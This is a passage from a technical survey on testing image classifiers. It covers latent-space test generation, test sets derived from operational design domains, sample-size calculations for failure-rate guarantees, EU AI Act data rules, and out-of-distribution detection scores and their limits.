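4. Replace each part of the new code with the closest entry in a learned list, then decode the result.
5. Run the classifier on the new image, and repeat with other anchors.

The fourth step is possible because LATTE uses a vector-quantised VAE, which builds its codes from a fixed list, here of 512 entries. This keeps the decoder to the kinds of code it has learned to handle. If z₀ is the seed's code and z₁ the anchor's, the third step gives

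z = z₀ + (E/10)(z₁ − z₀).

The tester chooses E, and Duan and colleagues use E = 3 because higher values produced few additional failures but moved the images further from their seeds. Above 5, the images increasingly resembled the anchor.

They counted an image as a failure if a single network's predicted label for it differed from the seed's or, in the test with two networks, if the networks disagreed on it. For the two-network test in the table, each method made 10,000 images. The last row adds up the networks' error rates on the ordinary test set, which gives the highest rate at which they could disagree there.

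| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 27.6% | 47.3% | 49.9% |
| CIT4DNN | 7.2% | 27.0% | 24.6% |
| SINVAD | 2.6% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Highest possible on the ordinary test set | 2.3% | 14.2% | 8.3% |

LATTE produced the most disagreements on every dataset. Its disagreements were also more varied, covering more pairs of conflicting labels even when the researchers compared equal numbers of failures from each method. Each method used its own generative model, so part of LATTE's lead may come from a better decoder.

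LATTE also led in the tests with one network. On MNIST, it changed the LeNet-4 network's predictions 2,982 times, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry, another latent-space method, and 322 for SINVAD. These counts are hard to convert into failure rates because the paper gives the budget both as 10,000 images in total and as 10,000 per seed. It also reports 2,875 failures for LeNet-5 in one place and more than 4,300 in another, apparently for the same setting.

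Duan and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, to check that the images stayed close to their seeds. On MNIST, the average distance was 0.11 for LATTE, 0.13 for SINVAD and 0.16 for Mimicry. LATTE's images were also the closest on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a small distance doesn't guarantee that the label stayed the same. Closing the gap at the top of a 4 changes few pixels and can turn it into a 9. LATTE is designed to move 4s towards 9s, and Duan and colleagues don't report asking people to label the results.

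### What a changed prediction leaves out

Duan and colleagues say themselves that a changed prediction is not a definitive error. They treat it as a sign that the network's decision is unstable. Suppose LATTE starts from a 4 that the network reads correctly and moves it towards a 9:

| What the new image shows | Network's answer | Counted as a failure? | Really an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
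| 9 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Could be either | 9 | Yes | Unclear |

The count therefore includes some correct answers and omits some errors. A method can also raise its count by making more ambiguous images. On MNIST, the network was less certain about LATTE's images than about the other methods' images, as we would expect if LATTE's were harder to read.

Disagreement between two networks is a firmer basis for detecting errors, because if an image has one correct label and the networks give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show which one, and two good networks can disagree on an ambiguous image. The test also misses errors that both networks share. For example, two networks that never saw a crossed 7 in training may both label it a 4.

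If people labelled 200 randomly chosen failures, they could estimate the share that were real errors to within about seven percentage points. They would also need to label some images on which the networks agreed, to find errors that the networks share.

### What the training data left out

The main limitation, which even perfect labels wouldn't remove, is that this measure misses kinds of input absent from the VAE's training data. If those data contain no crossed 7s, no cell represents them, so a test set can reach full coverage without including any.

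Adding a crossed 7 to the test set may not help either. The detector may discard it as implausible, so it would add nothing to coverage. If it passes, the encoder may map it to a cell that ordinary 7s already cover. Decoding a point from every cell is also unlikely to produce a crossed 7.

Two results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. When Dola and colleagues changed the brightness of MNIST digits, their detector rejected the vast majority as out-of-distribution. It might reject digits in faint pencil, which the school's system has to read, for the same reason. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, VAEs with only one or two latent numbers rebuilt a real test image of a 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9 because the 7 was unusual. Larger VAEs preserved more detail.

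A VAE can go somewhat beyond its training examples by recombining their features. If it learned from thick upright digits and thin slanted ones, it may be able to draw a thick slanted one, and a tester could discover that the test set has none. It is much less useful for finding features that its training data lacks. Speth and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't discover failure regions absent from the training data, and Kang and colleagues warn that a VAE will rarely draw faces from a group that was rare in its training set.

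Developers could train the VAE on a broader collection than the classifier's. If that collection included crossed 7s, the VAE might map them to separate cells, which the classifier's test set would leave empty. But to choose such a collection, the developers would need to know how the system's future users write.

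## Test sets built from a description of operating conditions

The developers of the school's digit reader could ask teachers how their pupils write. If some pupils cross their 7s, the developers can put crossed 7s on a list of things to test, even if none of their images contains one. More generally, people write down the conditions in which the system must work, which engineers call its operational design domain, and testers draw tests from that description instead of learning the input space from data. The description leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of.

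*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses automatic train operation as its main example. A driverless train has to recognise signals and obstacles on or near the track. A railway is easier to describe than a city street, but the description still has to cover the type of line, curves, road crossings, signals, stations, woods, weather and time of day.

### Complete and representative test sets

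A test set is complete if it includes every condition in the description, and representative if those conditions appear in the same proportions as in real operation.

Wiesbrock shows the difference with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. It labels 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly, and the developer has promised a customer in Germany an accuracy of 90%. Two testers each choose 1,000 images:

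| Images | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Random photographs in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The last row assumes three dogs for every four cats in Germany. Both testers' sets are complete, because each contains both animals, but neither is representative. The second tester would reject a classifier that performs as well as its developer promised. But at a kennel where nine in ten animals are dogs, 86% would be the right figure.

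Either tester could correct the result by weighting it:

(3/7) × 85% + (4/7) × 95% = 90.7%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The first tester has only 100 photographs of dogs, so the weighted accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 random photographs.

Combinatorial test sets, which cover every combination of a few conditions at a time, are complete in this sense but rarely representative. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, measured how this affects accuracy figures for a network trained on PETA, a collection of pedestrian images with labelled attributes. Test sets that gave all combinations of attributes equal weight produced a figure clearly different from the developer's, which was about 95.5%. Choosing images according to how common each attribute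 was brought the figure much closer to the developer's, even when the researchers only estimated those shares. Including the links between attributes brought it closer still.

All these test sets came from the network's training images, so the experiment shows that the right proportions reproduce the developer's average, but not that the average holds on the street. Combinatorial tests are still useful for finding faults, but the share of tests passed does not measure accuracy in use.

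### From a list of conditions to a test

Wiesbrock's method aims to make a test set both complete and representative:

1. List the things that can occur and their properties. A track, for example, has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. A structured list like this is called an ontology.
2. Divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Choosing one class for every property gives an abstract test case.
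3. Give the classes of each property their probabilities, ignoring all other properties. Weather records show how often it rains heavily, and railway statistics show what share of lines are urban.
4. State how the properties depend on each other. It doesn't snow on warm days, and high-speed lines have gentler curves.
5. Compute the probability of every abstract test case.
6. Draw abstract test cases with these probabilities, pick exact values within each class and turn them into images, for instance with a simulator.
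7. Run the system on them until a stopping rule is met.

The fifth step has to respect both the separate probabilities and the dependencies. Suppose 40% of days are warm and it snows on 5% of days. If the two were independent, 2% of days would be both warm and snowy. The rule against warm snow sets this to zero, so all the snow has to fall on cold days:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 55% |
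| Warm | 0% | 40% |

Here the rule leaves only one solution. With more classes, many tables can have the right totals, so the modeller describes the dependency as a function. For example, F(t) could be the typical temperature at time t, highest around midday. Of all the joint distributions p with the right totals, an algorithm picks the one that minimises

Σ p(t, T) |T − F(t)|,

where T is the temperature. This keeps temperatures as close to the typical curve as the totals allow. The modeller can then add noise so that some mornings are warm.

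Testers also have to decide how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock proposes dividing them into smaller classes until the system's failure rate is about the same for every input in a class, but concedes that testers can hardly ever do this systematically and recommends making the classes as fine as is practical.

The railway model is a demonstration. It uses uniform distributions in many places, and its cars don't slow down near crossings. A research project used a rudimentary model of this kind to generate simulated tests for an object detector, but Wiesbrock gives no results from these tests.

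Errors in the probabilities matter more when the target is stricter. In the cats and dogs example, getting the share of cats wrong by ten percentage points changes the accuracy by only one point. Suppose instead that a train's detector fails in 1 of every 100 dense-fog scenes and never otherwise. If 1% of scenes have dense fog, it fails once in 10,000 scenes, but if the real share is 3%, it fails three times as often. A strict guarantee therefore depends on knowing how common the rare conditions are, and these frequencies are often the hardest to measure.

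### How many tests a guarantee needs

If a system fails on a random input with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need enough tests that a system exactly at this limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

That is about 30,000 tests without a failure. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, a quick rule for other limits is n ≈ 3/p. If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 47,400 tests, and if they allow two, about 63,000.

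Goldman and Tsotsos give a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses for infrequently used parts at the strictest of four standard safety levels. For parts in continuous operation, the limit is one failure in 100 million hours. Showing by testing alone that a part meets this second limit would take 300 million hours without failure, or about 34,000 years.

Good systems often fail such a test. A system that fails once in 20,000 inputs is twice as good as required, but its chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row is only 22%. Wiesbrock gives a formula that also limits this kind of mistake:

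n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the lower rate that the developers expect. z₁ sets the chance of rejecting a system that fails at rate p, and z₂ sets the chance of accepting one that fails at rate p₀. Both are 1.645 if each chance is 5%. With p₀ at 1 in 10,000 and p at half that, the formula gives about 315,000 tests, ten times as many as the failure-free test.

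Looser claims take far fewer tests to check. Wiesbrock and Großmann work out a rule for checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, with a 20% chance of each kind of mistake. The rule requires 9,326 tests, of which at most 513 may fail. Even this rule is more lenient than it looks, because a system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would have about an even chance of passing.

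All these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 images in 17 minutes, but those images show only one short journey in one kind of weather.

### When every condition needs its own guarantee

If 0.1% of digits are written in faint pencil, a network that misreads 1 in 10,000 digits overall could still misread 1 in 10 of the faint ones.

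Wiesbrock gives an example in which a train may miss at most one person in 100 million. Suppose its detector misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average miss rate is about equal to the limit, although the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore applies the stopping rule to each group separately. Each group's tests follow the probabilities of all other conditions given that group, so they still represent the situations that people in the group are in.

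The table shows how many failure-free tests a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs, using the writing conditions and road-sign factors from earlier:

| Where the limit must hold | Tests |
|---|---|
| On average over all conditions | 30,000 |
| In each of ten writing conditions | 300,000 |
| In each of 1,125 pairs of road-sign conditions | At least 750,000 |
| In each of 9,765,625 combinations of road-sign conditions | 290 billion |

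Testing the pairs takes relatively few photographs because each one counts towards 45 pairs. The total would be higher if some pairs appeared more often than others.

Making many claims also increases the chance that at least one is wrong. If a system were exactly at the limit in all ten writing conditions, it would have a 40% chance of passing in at least one. To reduce that chance to 5%, testers could use 99.5% confidence for each condition, which takes about 53,000 tests per condition, or 530,000 in total.

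Where failures do less harm, developers can accept a higher limit on the failure rate and run fewer tests. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires only about 3,000 tests per condition.

### The argument that there are never enough images

In a paper subtitled "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images", Goldman and Tsotsos argue that sample-size calculations don't apply to most image test sets, because the images in them aren't a random sample.

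Suppose a system could meet N different images and the test set contains n of them. Let ρ be the correlation, over all N images, between being in the test set and being classified correctly. If the true accuracy is a, then the mean squared error of the measured accuracy is

E[ρ²] × ((N − 1)/n) × (1 − n/N) × a(1 − a).

For a random sample, E[ρ²] is 1/(N − 1), and for large N the formula reduces to the square of the usual binomial standard error. If the collectors tend to pick easy images, ρ is larger, and nobody can tell how large from the test set alone. Without any information about ρ, the best upper bound on the error doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

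Goldman and Tsotsos give an example in which ρ is about 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images. The measured accuracy would then be no more reliable than accuracy measured on 100 random images, with a typical error of up to five percentage points. They conclude that getting within five points requires testing at least half of all possible images, which is impossible if there are 10²⁰ of them.

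That conclusion doesn't apply to test sets of ordinary size. The same paper gives an upper bound of n/(N − n) on ρ² when the test set is small. For 10,000 images out of 10²⁰, ρ is therefore at most one in 100 million, far below 0.1. The number of possible images then matters very little compared with how much more accurate the network is on the kinds of image people collect than on the kinds it will meet.

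The weaker conclusion, that more images can't remove this bias, is correct. How much the bias matters depends on the accuracy someone needs to prove. Accuracy on the ImageNet replication was still 3.6 points lower than on the original test set after Engstrom and colleagues' correction. A bias of that size would hardly matter to someone choosing between networks with accuracies of 70% and 80%, but it is 360 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Goldman and Tsotsos's argument is strong in the cases they limit it to, where someone must show that a failure rate is below a set threshold.

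The argument's two main premises are that the test images are not a random sample and that nobody has outside information good enough to correct for how they were chosen. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend assessing how a model reaches its decisions rather than how accurate it is. But people can examine those decisions only on the images they have, so the problem of missing images remains.

### Stratified sampling, simulation and narrower conditions

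Stratified sampling gives a reason to doubt the second premise. Testers sample each condition separately and weight the results using outside figures for how common each condition is. This corrects wrong proportions between conditions, but collectors may still choose the easier images within each one. If the failure rate were the same for every input in a class, as Wiesbrock wants, it wouldn't matter which images they chose. But nobody can confirm that the rate is uniform for kinds of image missing from the test set.

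Stratified sampling can also make an estimate more precise. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend Neyman allocation, which assigns more tests to conditions where the results vary more. In its standard form, the number of tests in condition i is proportional to

φᵢ√(μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)),

where φᵢ is the condition's share of the data and μᵢ is its failure rate. Their version omits the square root. For the cats and dogs classifier, the standard form gives 551 dogs and 449 cats out of 1,000 images. This lowers the standard error only from 0.92 to 0.88 percentage points, so the main benefit here is getting the proportions right.

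A simulator can draw scenes at random with the probabilities given in the description of operating conditions, and label each one correctly. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Researchers moved a pedestrian around a scene and measured how accurately a network marked the pedestrian's outline at each position. The network did better on nearby pedestrians, as expected, but the results weren't symmetric, so something besides distance also mattered. Changing one condition at a time couldn't show whether the cause was the position itself or its combination with other conditions, such as low contrast and a partly hidden pedestrian.

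The researchers had also trained the network on images from the simulator, so the test gives little evidence of how the network performs on real streets. A random sample of simulated scenes supports a guarantee only about simulated scenes. To extend the guarantee to real scenes, testers need evidence that the system fails about equally often on both.

Developers can also narrow the operating conditions. Permitting three levels instead of five for each of the ten road-sign factors would cut the number of combinations from almost ten million to 59,049. A railway could run driverless trains on only one line and only in good visibility. Narrower conditions shorten the list and make random sampling more feasible, as in Goldman and Tsotsos's example of a single hospital's X-rays. But the limits have to hold in use, so if a school's system is only for digits in black pen, someone has to keep out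 forms filled in with pencil.

### What the rules ask of test data

According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, and developers must look for gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. The article sets no minimum number of tests, coverage score or failure rate.

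These requirements don't apply yet. A 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU product laws.

Article 10 won't apply directly to driverless trains or cars. The Act exempts AI in products covered by the rail and motor vehicle laws listed in *Annex I* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) from most of its requirements, so any similar duty would have to come from those sectors' own rules.

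ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise without any component breaking, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, and justify the criteria they use. Tests drawn from a list of conditions address the known scenarios. To find unknown ones, developers have to explore beyond the list, for example by driving on real roads.

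## Detecting unfamiliar inputs one at a time

A deployed network will receive some inputs unlike anything on its developers' list of operating conditions, however careful the list is. An OOD detector is meant to catch these inputs as they arrive. In the school's digit reader, for example, it could send a crossed 7 to a teacher instead of accepting the network's prediction.

### From a score to an alarm

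A detector gives each input x a score S(x), which is higher for inputs that seem more familiar. It accepts x if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. Developers can set λ using familiar images that they kept out of training. If 95% of these images score above λ, the detector will raise a false alarm on about 5% of familiar inputs.

The simplest response to flagged inputs is to abstain from classifying them, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Suppose the school's detector catches 95% of the faint-pencil digits, all of which the network misreads, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 digits, 2,000 of them in faint pencil, the network classifies 100 pencil digits and 7,600 others. It reads about 7,500 of these correctly, so its accuracy on the digits it classifies is 97.4%, compared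 with 79% without the detector. A teacher has to read the 2,300 flagged digits.

### Four common scores

Many detectors work on a trained network without retraining it. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compares the formulas of several. Some use the logits z₁, z₂, …, and others use the latent vector h(x).

Maximum softmax probability is the network's confidence in its answer:

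S(x) = maxₖ e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The energy score also depends on how large the logits are:

S(x) = log Σₖ e^(zₖ).

Logits of 7 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 3 and −3, but the energy scores are about 7 and 3.

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class centre μⱼ. It uses the covariance matrix C of the training vectors, so that a given distance counts for less in directions where those vectors vary a lot:

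S(x) = −minⱼ (h(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μⱼ).

The nearest-neighbour score is minus the average distance from h(x) to its k nearest training vectors.

As an example, a network tells 7s from 1s, and its latent vector consists of its two logits. Four training 7s have the vectors (5, 2), (7, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 4), and four training 1s have (1, 6), (3, 6), (2, 4) and (2, 8). The class centres are (6, 2) for the 7s and (2, 6) for the 1s. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 0.5 and the second has a variance of 2. The table gives the scores of four new inputs, with k = 1 and the distances shown without their minus signs.

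| Input | Logits | Confidence | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 7, 1 | 99.8% | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A digit halfway between 7 and 1 | 4, 4 | 50% | 4.7 | 10 | 2 |
| A letter P | 12, 2 | 99.995% | 12.0 | 72 | 5 |
| A letter T | 6, 2 | 98.2% | 6.0 | 0 | 1 |

Confidence and energy both rank the unclear digit as the least familiar and the P as the most familiar. Both distances rank the P as the least familiar. None of the four scores would reliably detect the T, because its vector is in the middle of the 7s.

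### Measuring a detector

One of the two numbers researchers usually report is AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

The second, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The "false positives" in its name are therefore missed detections. A detector with an FPR95 of 60% catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

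AUROC covers all thresholds, so it can be high even if the detector is weak at the threshold developers need. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a CLIP-based detector with an AUROC of 84% on one set of new classes but an FPR95 of 61%.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which a detector's detection rate and false alarm rate do not reflect. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2 in 100.

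In general, if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share d of them with a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

αd / (αd + (1 − α)f).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms in this example to be correct. At the school, where 20% of the digits are in faint pencil, 83% of the detector's alarms would be correct even at the 5% rate.

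The importance of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. A teacher can check a flagged digit in seconds. But a driverless train whose camera takes 30 pictures a second would average 1.5 false alarms a second, so it couldn't brake for every one.

### Detection on large benchmarks

Most benchmarks test whether a detector notices new classes. They call these classes "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they are very different. The table shows results for networks that classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ResNet-50 figures are averages over several test sets from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). The SCALE method rescales the latent vector before calculating the energy score.

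| Detector | New classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, ResNet-50 | Far | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| SCALE, ResNet-50 | Far | 96.5% | 16.5% |
| SCALE, ResNet-50 | Near | 81.4% | 59.8% |
| CLIP-based detector | Far (textures) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CLIP-based detector | Near (NINCO) | 84.2% | 60.9% |

Detectors have become good at flagging inputs from classes very different from the training classes, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, even recent detectors miss about 60% of inputs from similar classes.

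Good results on one network may not carry over to another. On ImageNet, Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 90.4% for SCALE with ResNet-50, but only 68.6% with a vision transformer and 60.1% with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. SCALE multiplies the latent vector by eʳ, where r is the sum of all its numbers divided by the sum of the largest ones. In ResNet-50 none of the numbers can be negative, so r is at least 1, but many newer networks allow negative numbers, which can make r small or even negative. A related method, ASH-S, fell from 89.7% with ResNet-50 to 22.7% with the transformer, much worse than guessing.

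Guglielmo and Masana's own method replaces the largest number in the vector with the average largest number from training, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Its AUROC was 86.6% with ResNet-50, lower than SCALE's, but stayed above 81% with the other two networks.

How well a detector works also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in different ways. No detector was best for every version. Average AUROC tended to rise with test accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then fell slightly. Developers therefore can't assume that a more accurate network will be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

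### Familiar classes in new conditions

A photograph of a cat in fog shows a familiar class in a new condition. The network can still label it correctly, but it cannot correctly label an animal outside its list of classes.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 14 methods, run on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, can detect such changes of condition. The smallest shift was to ImageNet-V2, the replication by Recht and colleagues.

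| New images of ImageNet classes | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 54% to 59% |
| Pictures from image generators | 50% to 61% |
| Synthetic corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 50% to 80% |
| Paintings, sketches and other renderings | 64% to 87% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, no detector caught more than 8% of the new images in ImageNet-V2, and random flagging would have caught 5%. Yet the networks that Recht and colleagues tested lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on these images. If the school's detector caught only 7% of the faint-pencil digits, abstaining would raise accuracy from 79.0% to 79.3%.

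A detector trained on labelled examples of original and shifted images could tell individual ImageNet-V2 photographs from ImageNet ones with an AUROC of 91%, even though many of the ImageNet-V2 photographs could just as well have been in ImageNet. Gabetni and colleagues' own method reached 96% without labels for the shifted images. It starts from a pool of unlabelled images, about half of them from the new source, and picks out those nearest to and farthest from the training images. It then repeatedly adds similar images to each group and trains a classifier to separate the two.

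This method needs a sample of the new data first, so it is more useful for sorting a known mixture than for catching the first strange input. It also transfers better to some shifts than to others. After training on pictures from image generators, it had an AUROC of 90% on ImageNet-V2, but after training on corrupted images, it averaged 64% on the three other sets. High scores also don't mean that the differences it detects cause errors, since two collections can differ in harmless ways, such as file compression.

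### Two questions that detectors answer instead

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these failures have a more basic cause than poor scoring formulas. Logit scores measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and because of feature collapse, the network may have discarded the features that would show this.

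In one experiment to show how distance scores fail, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate but gave dogs almost the same latent vectors as cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of just 53.7%.

They then measured how much of the problem remains in ImageNet networks when a detector has information it would normally lack, by training a linear classifier on latent vectors from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two on difficult test sets. A non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so the result doesn't show that the remaining error is irreducible for any feature-based method, as Li and colleagues claim.

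A second problem is choosing which features to use. Limiting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in the latent space raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding these directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others.

Logit scores fail in two ways. They can wrongly flag familiar images that are ambiguous, such as an ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these ambiguous images with images from new classes, AUROC was about 60%. Logit scores can also miss unfamiliar images that the network classifies confidently. A network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks, and ImageNet networks were no better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures.

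Across 14 networks and three sets of new images, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it missed about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues are right that uncertainty and distance are different from novelty, and the dog experiments show that this difference can make a detector fail. But an AUROC of 96.5% on very different classes shows that a detector can still be useful when uncertainty or distance usually matches novelty.

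### Larger models, outlier training and other remedies

Li and colleagues found that larger models help but don't solve the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of new classes, the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability was 77% for ResNet-50 and 56% for a very large vision transformer trained on web-scale data. Even the linear classifier with access to the unfamiliar images had an error of more than 5% with the large model. Some models improved sharply after training on a larger collection, but that collection included the supposedly new images.

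Outlier training teaches a network to give every class equal probability on a chosen set of unfamiliar images, much as Hein and colleagues did with noise. Li and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 network. The network got better at detecting most sets of new classes but not MNIST digits, probably because the digits were so unlike the outliers used in training. It also became more than 10% less accurate on familiar classes in new conditions. Outlier training could therefore do more harm than good if developers expect fog or a new camera.

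Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

Disagreement among several separately trained networks can also be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This disagreement partly reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as more familiar data are added, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar.

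A generative model seems closer to the right question, since it can estimate p_in(x), how likely x is under the familiar distribution. But the odds that x is unfamiliar are

(α / (1 − α)) × (p_out(x) / p_in(x)),

where p_out is the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. A low p_in(x) doesn't settle this ratio. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model of how common each breed is would rate a typical dog as 100 times stranger than a typical cat, which is no help to someone looking for other animals.

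### Predicting errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead discard the network's wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar. By that standard, it would be right to flag the digit halfway between 7 and 1, but not the cleaner radar images that Rainey and colleagues' networks classified correctly, even though those images were far from the training data.

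The ranking of detectors changes under this goal. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores separated correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones, and how well they separated each of these two groups from unfamiliar images. GRAM is a score based on statistics from many layers of the network.

| AUROC | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbour | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
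| Correct against misclassified | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| Correct against unfamiliar | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Misclassified against unfamiliar | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |

GRAM detects novelty equally well whether or not the network classifies the familiar images correctly, but it predicts errors on those images no better than chance. Maximum softmax probability often fails to distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This is a fault if the goal is to detect novelty, but it hardly matters if the system should abstain on both.

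This answers part of Li and colleagues' critique, since uncertainty about the label is relevant to whether the label is wrong. But the dogs that a network confidently classifies as trucks are both errors and unfamiliar inputs, and the confidence score doesn't identify them as either.

Combining scores might also help detect inputs that one score alone would miss. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to maximum softmax probability. This detected textures better for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the two other sets of new images.

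Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, instead designed a score that responds to a shift only if it affects the network's output. For a network output f and a training density p, the score is

Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

The gradient ∇f shows which changes to the input affect the output most, ∇log p points towards more typical inputs, and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. Under mild conditions, the score has an average of zero over the training distribution.

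Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and f(x) = x₁. The score is then −x₁. Adding 5 to every x₁ changes the average score from 0 to −5, while adding 5 to every x₂ leaves it at 0. A detector based on p alone would react equally to both shifts, even though the second has no effect on the output.

In Kozyra and Reinert's tests, the score closely followed the loss of accuracy, but its advantage over older methods depended on the kind of shift. The score also requires a second model to estimate ∇log p. For image classifiers, f is usually the softmax probability of the chosen class, which barely changes with the input when the network is very confident. The score could therefore be small for some confident errors, which confidence scores also miss.

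A system can also run several checks side by side. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) distinguishes three for aircraft. The first checks whether the input fits the stated operating conditions, and the second checks whether the outputs look unusual or inconsistent. The third checks whether the network's internal representation contains the features its predictions normally rely on, and an image could fail this check after passing the other two.

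### When detection can be learned at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

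They proved that this is impossible if the combinations are unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Suppose 10% of digits are zeros drawn as a plain ring, and 4% of letters are Os drawn the same way. If half the inputs are letters, the detector should accept rings as digits, because accepting them misclassifies 2% of all inputs and flagging them misclassifies 5%. If 90% of the inputs are letters, it should flag rings, because accepting them misclassifies 3.6% and flagging them only 1%. The best choice depends on how common letters are, which the detector can't learn from training digits, however many it has.

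Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri extended this result to algorithms with no limit on the complexity of their rules. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and without further assumptions, an algorithm can't determine whether a gap contains unfamiliar inputs or familiar ones missing from the training set.

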